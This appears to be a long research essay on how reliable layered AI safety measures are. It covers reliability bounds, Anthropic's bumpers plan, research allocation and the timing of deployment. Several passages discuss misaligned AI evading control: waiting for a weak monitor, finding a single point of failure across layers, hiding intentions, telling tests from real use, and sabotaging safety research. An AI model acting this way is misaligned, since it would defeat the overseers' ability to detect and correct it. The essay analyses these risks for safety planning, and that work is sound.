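If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

Independence is easier to defend here because whether B has a flaw doesn't depend on the demand. A hard demand can only expose a flaw that B already has, and step 3 already assumes that such a flaw makes B fail every time A fails. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains this with two urns. One contains all possible demands, with black balls for those on which A fails. The other contains all the programs that B's developers might have written, with black balls for the flawed ones. The colour of a ball drawn from one urn doesn't affect the colour of a ball drawn from the other.

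### The doubts that remain

The multiplication in step 4 assumes that the assessors (the people judging the system's safety) know both probabilities. In practice, they have to estimate them, and the estimates may be linked. If A fails in testing, for instance, assessors may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also make a flaw in B more likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an even chance that the developers understood the problem well. If they did, *p*A is 0.0002 and *p*B is 0.002, and if they didn't, both are nine times as high. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, as in the Sizewell-style example, and the product of these averages is 1 in 100,000. But the average of the two possible products is about 1.6 in 100,000, because *p*A and *p*B are both high in the same case.

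Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term, *C*, for the probability of a common-cause failure, which they assume would defeat both layers with certainty. The chance of system failure is then at most:

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*. With the earlier figures for A and B, the total is about 2 in 100,000. If B's chance of having a flaw were ten times smaller, the total would still be about 1.1 in 100,000, because once the layers are good, almost all the remaining risk comes from whatever they share.

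The Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel over Europe in 2005 shows how a system and its backup can fail because of the same mistake. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between the plane's tanks. Both had faults, and the one in charge could not send commands to the pumps, so two engines stopped although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed completely. The designers had misjudged when a computer should count as working, and that mistake disabled both the pumps and the warning.

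Assessors who don't want to estimate *C* can use Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo's rule of multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. If they are 95 percent sure that *p*A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90 percent sure that *p*B is too, they can be at least 85 percent sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. The rule holds however the two doubts are related, but it doesn't limit the risk in the remaining 15 percent of cases.

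It is also hard to find evidence that a layer is perfect. A long run without failures could mean that it is perfect or that it fails extremely rarely, and no amount of testing can rule out the second explanation. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, a failure rate below some tiny number *ε*. If *p*B is now the chance that B isn't even quasi-perfect, the system's failure rate is at most:

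*ε*(1 − *p*B) + *p*A × *p*B

Allowing for the possibility that B may sometimes fail adds the small first term, but it also makes testing useful. In one of the paper's illustrations, the upper limit on *p*B starts at 10 percent, then falls to 2.5 percent after 100,000 demands without a failure and to about one in a million after ten million.

The more often the layer must work, the smaller *ε* has to be. A reactor's protection system might be needed 100 times in 50 years, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 gives it a 99 percent chance of working every time. For an AI safety method that had to work a billion times, *ε* would have to be far too small to show by testing.

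Another possible source of evidence is the record of earlier systems. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) shows how to use that record when developers have built several similar systems by the same process and none has failed in long use. A new robust method for AI would have no such record.

### Applying the result to AI

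In an AI system, layer A could be a monitor and layer B a robust method. Littlewood and Rushby's limit applies to a single demand. Over many demands, the total risk rises towards *p*B but never exceeds it, as with any single method that may have a hidden flaw. If the monitor fails once in 1,000 demands and the robust method has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, the risk of catastrophe is at most 6.3 percent over 1,000 demands and 10 percent over any number. These figures leave out common causes of failure. The monitor alone would almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 demands.

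But the calculation assumes that demands arrive at random. An AI trying to escape control could wait for a situation where the monitor is weak, and the limit could then reach 10 percent on the first serious attempt. The safest approach against such an AI is to count only on the layer that may be perfect.

Sizewell's second system was also a good candidate for perfection because it was simple. Littlewood and Rushby think a claim of perfection is most plausible for a layer that is very simple or has a machine-checked proof, and preferably both. A method like ARC's isn't simple, because it has to analyse an enormous neural network. A switch that cuts off an AI's computing power is simple, but something still has to decide when to use it.

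### Why a proof does not make a method perfect

A proof can show that a system meets its specification, but the specification can be wrong. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instruments went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset because it was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor met its specification, so proving that it did would not have helped the pilots.

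The physical world can also break a proof's assumptions. Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that they aren't calling for provably safe AI. They give the example of a proof that a program can't change a certain cell of a computer's memory. An attack called rowhammer can still change that cell by rapidly changing the cells on either side, which disturbs it electrically. The proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes ideal transistors, and real ones behave differently.

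These doubts add up. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance that the specification leaves out something dangerous, a 2 percent chance that the hardware breaks an assumption, and a 1 percent chance that the proof contains a mistake. If these are independent, the probability of non-perfection is about 8 percent. Checking the proof by machine might remove the last doubt, but the total would still be about 7 percent.

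Yudkowsky and Soares think it is probably impossible, even in principle, to prove that a superintelligence will be good, and they approve of society taking justified risks. They demand less than *Bounding the impact of AGI*, which argued that only proof could make the risk tolerable. But this doesn't make them more optimistic about imperfect methods. They compare today's AI development to a car heading for a cliff and think the car should stop, because the danger is much larger than the small doubt that a proof would leave.

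### Whether a superhuman AI would defeat every layer

In the comments on Fox and Sotala's post, someone asked what the backup plan was if a safety proof turned out to be wrong. The writer Gwern proposed many levels of security, so that an error in one would not bring down the whole system. One level could be a box, a restricted environment with triggers that signal when the AI does something it shouldn't.

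Another commenter objected that a superhuman AI could predict people well enough to trick them into revealing where the triggers were. Gwern replied that every layer was expected to be fallible, but that an AI is less likely to get past two layers than one, unless their failures are perfectly correlated or adding layers weakens the existing ones. The commenter accepted the logic but thought perfect correlation was practically certain, because a superhuman AI would find a single point of failure that people hadn't thought of. Gwern said this ascribed magical powers to the AI and left the discussion.

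In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, Gwern and his opponent disagreed about *C*, the chance that the AI finds a single point of failure. Suppose there are five layers and the AI has a 50 percent chance of getting past each one independently, so it gets past all five about 3 percent of the time. If *C* is 10 percent, the total risk is about 13 percent. If *C* is 50 percent, the total is about 52 percent, and at 99 percent the layers add almost no safety. Gwern was right that imperfect layers usually add some safety. His opponent could still be right about an AI far more intelligent than people, because *C* probably rises as the AI becomes more capable. Anyone arguing for layers should therefore say how capable an AI the argument covers.

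A third commenter thought Gwern's point was true but irrelevant. As this commenter understood Yudkowsky, layers around an AI with badly designed goals would add some safety, but not enough to justify building it. This is again the difference between ranking options by risk and setting a fixed limit on risk.

Yudkowsky himself accepted triggers as a fallback, because they might reveal that an approach is unsafe early enough for people to abandon it. He objected to using them as the main strategy. In his view, people who detect a problem, correct it and then declare the AI back on track are doing something suicidal that they think might have an 80 percent chance of working.

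### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a more careful version of the strategy Yudkowsky rejected. The plan is for "early AGI", meaning systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. The paper argues that developers should give priority to catching and correcting misalignment, because understanding alignment thoroughly could easily take many years and competition means nobody can count on having that long.

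Developers would first train a model with existing methods and audit it, for example by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. If the model kept failing in the same way, they would change plans. They would release it only once it seemed well aligned, and would keep monitoring it afterwards.

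Anthropic doesn't expect any single bumper to be reliable, but it argues that about six good ones should be enough, because a misaligned model would have to get past all of them at once. The model would have to hide its intentions in both its written reasoning and its internal workings, and tell real opportunities from tests. At this level of capability, people could still spot-check its work.

The plan assumes that the bumpers are "largely-independent", and this assumption most needs testing. Anthropic proposes that researchers who know every bumper try to build a misaligned model that gets past them all. If they succeed, they have found a common-cause failure, but failing is weaker evidence of independence because there are many possible misaligned models they didn't try. When Anthropic wrote the plan, thorough testing might have caught essentially all the naturally occurring misalignment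 it had seen. That record is less reassuring because Anthropic has since admitted that its audits gave no warning of the severe misalignment behind its 2026 cybersecurity incidents.

Repeating the process also risks selecting a model that is good at passing the tests. Anthropic estimates that developers with excellent, varied bumpers could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without weakening the bumpers much, but that a handful of repeats could be too many for developers with only two or three bumpers.

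Even if the bumpers stay equally good, passing them is weaker evidence that a model is safe after several others have failed. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the bumpers catch 90 percent of dangerously misaligned models and never raise a false alarm. Suppose also that alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, so that 20 percent of training attempts produce a dangerous model, or hard, so that 95 percent do. If the first model passes, it has a 12 percent chance of being dangerous. If five models fail and the sixth passes, the sixth has about a 65 percent chance of being dangerous, because the failures are strong evidence that alignment is hard. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest when developers have already had to correct many models. Anthropic's instruction to change plans after repeated failures is a reasonable answer, but the plan doesn't specify how many failures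 are too many.

Anthropic also expects the bumpers to become less reliable once AI systems are far better than people at reasoning, since such systems might find ways round them that no human tester had thought of. It hopes that by then early AGI systems will be able to do much of the safety research, which makes the bumpers a temporary measure. In terms of the formula, Anthropic expects *f* to rise and hopes that *a* will rise at least as fast. But the AI systems doing the research would themselves need the bumpers. A misaligned model that got past them could sabotage work on the robust method, so a single failure could both weaken the temporary protection and delay its replacement.

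## Dividing research effort and deciding when to switch

With Fox and Sotala's numbers, keeping the imperfect method as a fallback gave a 24.4 percent chance of success, assuming people could pursue both methods at full strength. Most funders and teams have to divide a fixed amount of money or time between the two.

### When splitting the effort loses

Suppose half the effort gives half the readiness. The robust method is then ready in 5 percent of futures instead of 10. The imperfect method is ready in 20 percent instead of 40, so it has an 8 percent chance of being both ready and effective. With a baseline of zero, the chance of a good outcome is:

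0.05 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.126

That 12.6 percent is worse than the 16 percent from putting everything into the imperfect method. But if half the effort gives 70 percent of the readiness, the two methods together give 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.112, or 17.4 percent, and splitting is better. The two choices tie when half the effort gives about 64 percent of the readiness.

The decision therefore depends on whether returns diminish, so that each extra researcher adds less than the one before. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan assumes that the speed of capability research grows with the square root of its computing power, so half the computing power gives 71 percent of the speed. If readiness followed the same rule, an even split would give 17.6 percent,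 and the best split, with about a quarter of the effort on the robust method, would give 18.2 percent. But the square-root rule is an assumption about capability research, and safety research could behave quite differently. The best split gains only about 2 percentage points if the rule holds, while an even split loses more than 3 if returns do not diminish.

The randomness of breakthroughs doesn't by itself make returns diminish fast enough to favor splitting the effort. Suppose each method needs one breakthrough before a fixed deadline, and halving the effort halves the yearly rate of that breakthrough. With half the effort each, the robust method's chance of being ready falls from 10 to 5.1 percent and the imperfect method's from 40 to 22.5 percent, which gives a 13.7 percent overall chance of success. Faster diminishing returns would have to come from the research itself, for example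 if researchers duplicate each other's work. Large projects can instead have increasing returns. If a method needs six years of a whole team's time and the deadline is eight years away, half the team won't finish in time.

The ideal split applies to the field as a whole, so individual researchers shouldn't divide their own time the same way. If the square-root rule holds and the field puts only 10 percent of its effort into the robust method, the next researcher adds about 1.6 times as much by joining that work as by joining the other 90 percent. That researcher should work only on the robust method, and so should later arrivals until its share reaches about a quarter.

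In Gan's main scenario, a company can also raise the safety share of its computing power from 5 to almost 15 percent if its customers accept an 11.5 percent loss of service. Safety knowledge then grows only about 36 percent faster, partly because half of the learning in the model needs no dedicated computing power. Knowledge gained early reduces all the later risk. If the company does more of the extra work near the start, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger was lower to begin with. These figures follow from risk judgments in an example by the AI Futures Project, so they aren't forecasts.

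In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) also prefers early work, all else equal, partly because more people will probably work on the same risks later.

### A fast idea and a slower search

A team that would lose by splitting its effort can still work on both methods in turn. In *On Risk and Time Pressure*, Carnehl and Schneider (2022) worked out the best order for a similar problem. Their main example is an entrepreneur who has to reach a milestone before her money runs out. She can launch her first product idea straight away or do customer research to look for a better one.

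The entrepreneur's first idea is fast but may be fundamentally flawed, in which case it will never succeed. Otherwise, it has the same chance of succeeding each month she works on it. Customer research progresses at a known rate, but she then needs more time to turn that progress into a working product, so it is worth less as the deadline approaches and nothing at the deadline itself. Every month of work costs her something, and she stops as soon as she has a solution.

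The longer she works on the fast idea without success, the less likely it is to be sound. Let *p* now be the initial chance that it is sound, and *k* the yearly rate of success if it is. After *t* years of work on it without success, the chance that it is sound is:

*p* exp(−*kt*) / (*p* exp(−*kt*) + 1 − *p*)

If, for illustration, *p* is 60 percent and *k* is 0.5, the chance that the first idea is sound falls to about 36 percent after two years of work without success. Out of 100 such ideas, 60 are sound, and 38 of those succeed within two years. Of the 62 that remain, 22 are sound, or about 36 percent. Her estimate doesn't change while she does customer research, because she learns nothing about the first idea.

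Carnehl and Schneider explain the best order by considering one case without a deadline and another in which work costs nothing. Suppose that on the slow route, research takes 2.5 years on average to make progress and conversion takes another 2.5, and that both routes lead to equally good products at the same cost per year. If the fast route's idea is sound, that route takes two years on average, 40 percent as long as the slow one.

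Without a deadline, she should start with the fast idea if it has more than a 40 percent chance of being sound, and give it up when the chance falls to 40 percent. If the chance starts at 60 percent, it takes about 1.6 years to fall that far. She then does research for as long as necessary and never goes back to the fast idea, since the research doesn't lose value over time.

If there is a deadline but work costs nothing, she should do the opposite. If the deadline is far enough away, she starts with research, while there is still time to make use of any progress. With the same numbers, she switches to the fast idea about 2.6 years before the deadline. Carnehl and Schneider call this last stage a "Hail Mary", after the desperate long pass that American football teams throw when time is running out.

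When there is both a deadline and a cost of working, someone who has plenty of time and is optimistic about the fast idea does best to try it first, because it might save her a lot of work. She switches to research when her belief in it has fallen, and returns to the fast idea when new research progress would probably come too late to convert. Someone less optimistic starts with research, and someone with very little time works only on the fast idea. Under the paper's assumptions, nobody should return to research after leaving it, because the time left for conversion keeps shrinking whatever they work on.

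### False starts

Trying the fast idea first saves work but lowers the chance of success. Carnehl and Schneider prove this for the case in which conversion succeeds at a constant rate. Someone who works on the fast idea, then the slow one, then the fast one again could raise the chance of success by moving all the work on the fast idea to the end.

For example, with the same numbers and a deadline six years away, the entrepreneur could spend 1.5 years on the fast idea, 2.5 on research and the last 2 on the fast idea again, unless research produces something to convert. She then succeeds 70 percent of the time. If she does the research first and leaves the fast idea for the last 3.5 years, she succeeds 72 percent of the time. The only reason to choose the first plan is that it saves her about three months of work on average.

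People who study startups call this a *false start*. An entrepreneur might reasonably give up 2 percentage points to save three months, but someone trying to prevent a catastrophe probably shouldn't. So if the deadline is known, the case where work costs nothing is the better guide for safety research, and it favours starting with the slow method.

Researchers may still prefer quick results for their own reasons. Giving them more time doesn't correct this, since Carnehl and Schneider find that a longer deadline never shortens the first stage of fast work. A funder can instead set a deadline earlier than the real one, which can lead researchers to start the slow search sooner and make that search more likely to produce the solution. But if the deadline is too short, they will skip the slow search and go straight to a last-ditch attempt.

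Researchers who start out more confident in the fast idea can also be less likely to succeed overall, because they wait longer to look for alternatives. Carnehl and Schneider suggest that governments may be making this mistake with the Paris climate agreement, by starting with measures such as incentives for electric cars and turning to larger changes too late.

### When the deadline could come at any moment

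The advice to start with the slow method depends on knowing roughly when the deadline will come. Carnehl and Schneider note that their result about which method to try first still holds if the deadline is random but becomes more likely over time. But if the deadline is equally likely to come at every moment, there is never a final stretch to save the fast method for.

With a random deadline averaging five years and the other numbers unchanged, the best plan is to work on the fast idea for about 2.3 years and then switch permanently to research. This succeeds 51 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for research alone. The fast idea comes first because an early deadline would probably arrive before research had produced anything usable. So two researchers who agree about both methods could reasonably work in opposite orders if one trusts a forecast of the deadline and the other doesn't.

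### A flawed method can look finished

Part of the model fits AI safety well. Like the entrepreneur's research, a theoretical result from a group like ARC would take time to convert into something developers could use on a real system. But people in the model discover that an idea is flawed because it never works, whereas a flawed safety method can pass every test and look finished.

Suppose a safety method has a 60 percent chance of being sound. A sound method passes its developers' tests at a rate of 0.5 a year, and a flawed one passes at half that rate. A method that passes almost at once has a 75 percent chance of being sound. That chance falls to about 65 percent if the method passes after two years of attempts and to 46 percent after five, because flawed methods are more likely to take that long. If flawed methods pass as easily as sound ones, passing is no evidence of soundness, and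 the chance stays at 60 percent.

The entrepreneur stops working at her first success. A safety team that stopped at its first success after two years would have a 35 percent chance of relying on a flawed method with no replacement in development. So researchers shouldn't end the slow search when the fast method looks finished. That may even be the best time to strengthen the slow search, because the people who built the fast method are then free to help.

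### The last date for starting a fallback

A team that begins with the robust method has to know when to stop and build a quicker fallback. The last date for starting the fallback is the deadline minus the time needed to build it. If the deadline is five years away and the fallback takes two years, the team has to start it by the end of year three.

Suppose instead that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between three and seven years from now. The average is still five years, but a team that starts the fallback at the end of year three has only a 50 percent chance of finishing it in time. To have a 90 percent chance, the team has to start within about 1.4 years, and to be certain, it has to start within one year.

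Starting early has a cost, because the team might have found the robust method if it had kept looking. The table compares three starting dates for a team that can do only one thing at a time. The robust method needs a breakthrough, which takes ten years on average, and then two years of conversion, after which it is fully reliable. The fallback takes two years to build and is 40 percent reliable, and the baseline is zero. If the breakthrough comes before the starting date, the team converts it instead of building the fallback. Once the team has built the fallback, it returns to the robust method. (All the numbers are illustrations.)

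| When the team starts the fallback | Chance of a good outcome, deadline fixed at 5 years | Chance of a good outcome, deadline between 3 and 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 46% | 46% |
| After 1 year | 46% | 48% |
| After 3 years | 56% | 37% |

Waiting three years to start the fallback is the best choice with the fixed deadline, because the team gets the longest useful search and still finishes the fallback just in time. With the uncertain deadline, the same wait is the worst of the three options, and the best is to start the fallback after one year, the latest start that guarantees it will be ready.

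Delays in building the fallback make the date even earlier. If the fallback is equally likely to take two years or four, a team that starts today has an 88 percent chance of finishing before the uncertain deadline, so it is already too late for a 90 percent chance. Some real projects may be in this position. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), many of the preparations it describes may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines.

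A team can also gain time by doing the slowest parts of the fallback in advance. If this cuts the remaining work from two years to six months, the team can wait 2.5 years instead of one before switching and still be certain to finish. The preparation takes time away from the robust method, but the team can choose when to do it, and the work stays useful if the forecast changes.

### Planning without a forecast

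Sometimes nobody can give even a believable range for the deadline. Computer scientists have studied a similar problem with programs whose running time must be set in advance, and which may give a meaningless answer if stopped early. One solution, from *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991), is to run the program repeatedly, with more time on each attempt.

*Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) explains why each attempt should take twice as long as the last. If attempts take 1, 2, 4, 8 years and so on, then once the first is done, the longest finished attempt will always have taken at least a quarter of the total time passed. The worst time for a deadline is just before an attempt ends. If it comes just before the end of year 7, the four-year attempt is unfinished and the longest finished one took two years, about 29 percent of the time.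 In later rounds the worst case gets closer to 25 percent. No other schedule can guarantee a larger share. If each attempt takes *m* times as long as the last, the guaranteed share is (*m* − 1)/*m*², which is 25 percent for doubling and 22 percent for tripling.

A team with a forecast of the deadline can schedule its attempts so that one taking half of the available time ends exactly on the predicted date. If the forecast is wrong, the team is still guaranteed a finished attempt that took a quarter of the available time. But if the deadline comes even a day early, the long attempt is unfinished and the team has only about that quarter. Aiming to finish 20 percent early lowers the share from 50 to 40 percent if the forecast is right, but the long attempt will then be finished even if the deadline comes up to 20 percent early.

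Planning with a range of possible dates can be less fragile. In *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) assume that the team has a probability for each possible deadline. If those probabilities are right, the team can schedule its attempts so that the longest one it finishes takes, on average, at least about 36 percent of the average time available. The team also keeps the guarantee of a quarter. For the hardest distribution they studied, small errors in the probabilities reduce the 36 percent figure only gradually.

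In safety research, the doubling rule means finishing a quick method first and then starting on better ones that take longer. The guarantee assumes that every attempt starts from nothing, which is too pessimistic if researchers can reuse what they have learned. But the guarantee covers only the length of the longest finished attempt, and a longer attempt is not necessarily more effective. If preventing catastrophe requires a method that takes six years of work, a team that worked only on that method would finish in year 6, while a team that first made attempts of 1, 2 and 4 years would finish in year 13. The rule therefore suits methods that improve steadily with more work better than those that are useless until complete.

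### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

Google DeepMind also plans for a deadline it can't predict. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same choice between robust methods that may come too late and ad hoc ones that are ready sooner, "but with rough edges".

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", a paper from Google DeepMind, considers it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, though it treats the timing as highly uncertain. It therefore proposes an "anytime" approach, made up of measures that developers can put in place quickly whenever they become necessary. Computer scientists use the same word for programs that can give a reasonable answer whenever someone interrupts them.

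For this reason, Shah and colleagues focus on methods that fit easily into how developers already build AI. Some are meant to produce a well-behaved model, for example by using AI systems to help people find flaws in another system's answers. Others, such as monitoring and limits on what a model can access, are meant to prevent severe harm even if the model is misaligned. In 2008, co-author Shane Legg had made a similar case against waiting for a robust solution.

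Forecasts of AI have a poor record, so Shah and colleagues don't plan around a single date. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In a similar survey in 2023, the date was 2047. An analysis of 95 older predictions found that experts' forecasts contradicted one another and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

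Like Garriga-Alonso, Shah and colleagues expect developers to learn from each generation of AI, which works only if AI improves without large sudden jumps. They accept that progress could become very fast in calendar time, but they expect capabilities to grow fairly smoothly with computing power and research effort. Being able to install a method quickly at any time is little evidence that it will be reliable, because if capabilities did jump, developers could be using it on a system far more capable than any they had tried it on.

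Shah and colleagues recommend this focus for a leading developer's main safety effort, not for the whole field. They also think it is worth investing in slower research that could provide more safety, such as applying formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving properties of systems) to AI, but their paper leaves that research out of scope. If other developers choose the same focus, slow projects will depend mostly on outside groups such as ARC and their funders.

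## Deciding whether to deploy now or buy more time

Once a dangerous AI system exists, its developer can deploy it with the safety methods that are ready or hold it back while researchers improve them. Waiting makes sense as long as it reduces the risk from deployment more than it increases other risks. Several models of AI timing use this rule, but they make different assumptions about what makes waiting dangerous, so the best wait ranges from none to decades depending on the model.

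### When another month is worth it

Suppose that a system would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if its developer deployed it today. Safety research lowers that risk by 5 percent of its current value each month, so it would be 19 percent next month and about 18 percent the month after. But each month of waiting carries a 0.3 percent chance of some other catastrophe that a safe system would have prevented, such as an engineered pandemic. (All these numbers are illustrations.)

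The first month of waiting lowers the deployment risk by 1 percentage point. The 0.3 percent hazard that month lowers the chance of a good outcome by about 0.24 points, because it only matters in the 81 percent of futures where deployment would have gone well. As the deployment risk falls, each further month removes less of it, while the loss from the hazard stays almost the same.

Let *p* now be the deployment risk, *g* the share of it that a month of research removes, and *h* the monthly hazard of waiting. Another month gains *gp* and costs *h*(1 − *p* + *gp*). The gain is larger when:

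*p* > *h* / (*g* + *h* − *gh*)

With the numbers above, waiting stops paying when the deployment risk reaches about 5.7 percent, which takes some 25 months.

| Months of waiting | Risk at deployment | Chance of a catastrophe while waiting | Overall chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 80.0% |
| 12 | 10.8% | 3.5% | 86.0% |
| 25 | 5.5% | 7.2% | 87.6% |
| 36 | 3.2% | 10.3% | 86.9% |
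| 60 | 0.9% | 16.5% | 82.7% |

The developer doesn't need to find the exact month. Deploying about a year too early adds 1.6 percentage points of risk here, and about a year too late adds 0.7. Errors in the two rates matter more. If the hazard of waiting were 1 percent a month, the developer should wait only about four months. If research removed only 1 percent of the risk each month, the limit would be 23 percent and the developer should deploy at once, because waiting would add danger and gain almost nothing.

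The assumption that risk falls steadily fits an imperfect method that researchers keep improving. A robust method may instead arrive in one breakthrough, in which case the race formula gives the chance that it arrives before a catastrophe. A developer whose imperfect method is 80 percent reliable should wait for a fully reliable one if this chance is above 80 percent. If the risk of catastrophe during the wait is 0.3 percent a month, the breakthrough would have to take less than about seven years on average. If the imperfect method were only 40 percent reliable, as in Fox and Sotala's example, the limit would be about 42 years. But no single developer could hold back a technology for that long, so 0.3 percent is far too low an estimate unless rivals wait too.

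### Why selfish actors wait less

Damon Binder published a simple version of the waiting rule in 2021. He distinguished the risk of remaining in a vulnerable state from the risk of the transition out of it. The risk of remaining includes nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a safe superintelligence might prevent. The transition risk is that the superintelligence itself causes a catastrophe.

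If the risk from deployment falls by 10 percent a year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should deploy when the deployment risk reaches about 1 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational. In his model, humanity should eventually deploy even a very dangerous system, because a constant background risk makes extinction certain in the long run. That conclusion depends on the assumption that the background risk is constant. If people can make nuclear war and pandemics less likely in other ways, they have less reason to gamble on AI.

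A government or company may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. Suppose a government thinks it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and that a superintelligence would protect it. By the same rule, it should deploy when the risk is about 9 percent, although the best limit for humanity is 1 percent.

Binder pointed out that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the total risk. Suppose deploying carries a 12 percent risk no matter who does it, and only one careful group is making progress on safety. If the group keeps its work secret, the government keeps waiting, and after about 24 years the group can deploy at a 1 percent risk. The total risk, including the background risk during the wait, is about 3 percent. If the group instead publishes a technique that lowers everyone's risk to 8 percent, the government deploys immediately,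 and the total risk is 8 percent.

The example depends on the government making no progress of its own. If its own researchers would have lowered the risk from 12 to 9 percent within a few years, it would have deployed then anyway, and publishing the technique would have reduced the risk slightly. A group that wants to keep a technique secret should therefore have good reason to think that less careful actors would keep waiting without it.

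### The interests of people alive today

Binder's rule gives a very different answer if waiting endangers each person individually. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes that a superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

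In his simplest model, people either launch a superintelligence immediately or never do. If they never do, they live another 40 years on average. If they launch and it goes well, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching increases life expectancy unless the chance of disaster is above 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years.

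Bostrom then supposes that people can wait while safety research lowers the risk, but that 2.5 percent of them die each year in the meantime. If research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, they should launch when it falls to about 19 percent. With the same rate of research, Binder's limit for humanity was 1 percent. Almost all of the difference comes from what counts as a harm of waiting, which is 2.5 percent a year if it includes ordinary deaths and 0.1 percent if it includes only extinction.

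The table shows some of the best waits that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives for this model.

| How much research lowers the risk each year | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short if safety research is very fast, because most of the work is soon done. It can also be short if research is very slow, because people would die during a longer wait while safety improved little.

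The advice on when to launch is much more dependable for people who expect safety research to be fast than for those who expect it to be slow. If the current risk is 50 percent and research lowers it by 1 percent a year, people should launch now. But if they care 3 percent less about each later year of life, they should wait 29 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, they should again launch now. When research lowers the risk by 50 percent a year, the wait stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under the same changes.

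Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after AGI exists but before its full deployment, when researchers could study the actual system and use it to help with safety work. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that we should reach AGI quickly and then deploy it slowly. In one scenario, research lowers the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent a year for the five years after that. If the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5 percent. That length follows almost directly from his plausible assumption that safety research makes fast progress at first.

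The developer can also decide how long to wait based on test results. In another of Bostrom's models, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a system is equally likely to have a risk of 5 percent or 50 percent, so its average risk is 27.5 percent. If it passes one test, the average falls to about 20 percent, and if it fails, the average rises to about 46 percent. The developer can then launch safe systems sooner and hold dangerous ones longer. This requires that the system can't recognise or manipulate the tests, and current alignment tests don't guarantee that.

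### Whether the model accepts too much risk

A commenter objected that a 97 percent chance of human extinction is acceptable under Bostrom's simplest model. Bostrom replied that he had not meant the model to show this, and that his later models include factors it leaves out. The commenter answered that high risks are also acceptable under the later models. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, under those models people should launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 percent.

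The commenter criticized Bostrom's basic model by comparing two deals. The first has a 32 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives everyone a very long life. The second kills 32 percent of people for certain and gives the rest very long lives. They are equally good under the model because they produce the same average life expectancy. Most people would find the second deal horrible, and the first is arguably worse because it could also prevent all future generations from existing.

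This is a strong objection to using the model as a policy guide, but Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and that choosing the best date would require considering other important factors. The model is more useful as a warning about how people may behave. People who care only about their own lifespans are like the selfish government in Binder's example, and they may accept a gamble that is far too risky for everyone who could live later.

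In Bostrom's basic model, the risk keeps falling as safety research progresses, so if the best wait is three years now, it will be two years next year. The commenter also suspected that people who followed the model would never launch, because the recommended wait would still be three years next year. That would be true if safety research achieved nothing in the meantime. Bostrom does think that people could keep postponing for other reasons, like a swimmer who never feels ready to enter cold water.

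### Danger from each model and from each advance

A company releases a series of increasingly capable models, although Binder and Bostrom treat deployment as a single event. Even a model kept for internal use can be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides the danger into two parts. *State hazard* comes from having a model of a certain capability and builds up with every month the model is in use. *Step hazard* comes from training a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet and depends on how much capability increases.

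If a company develops AI more slowly, it spends more months with each model, so total state hazard rises while total step hazard stays the same. A pause adds no step hazard, but the existing model's state hazard continues. Slowing down therefore helps only if people use the time to make the models safer. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both hazards for every later AI model.

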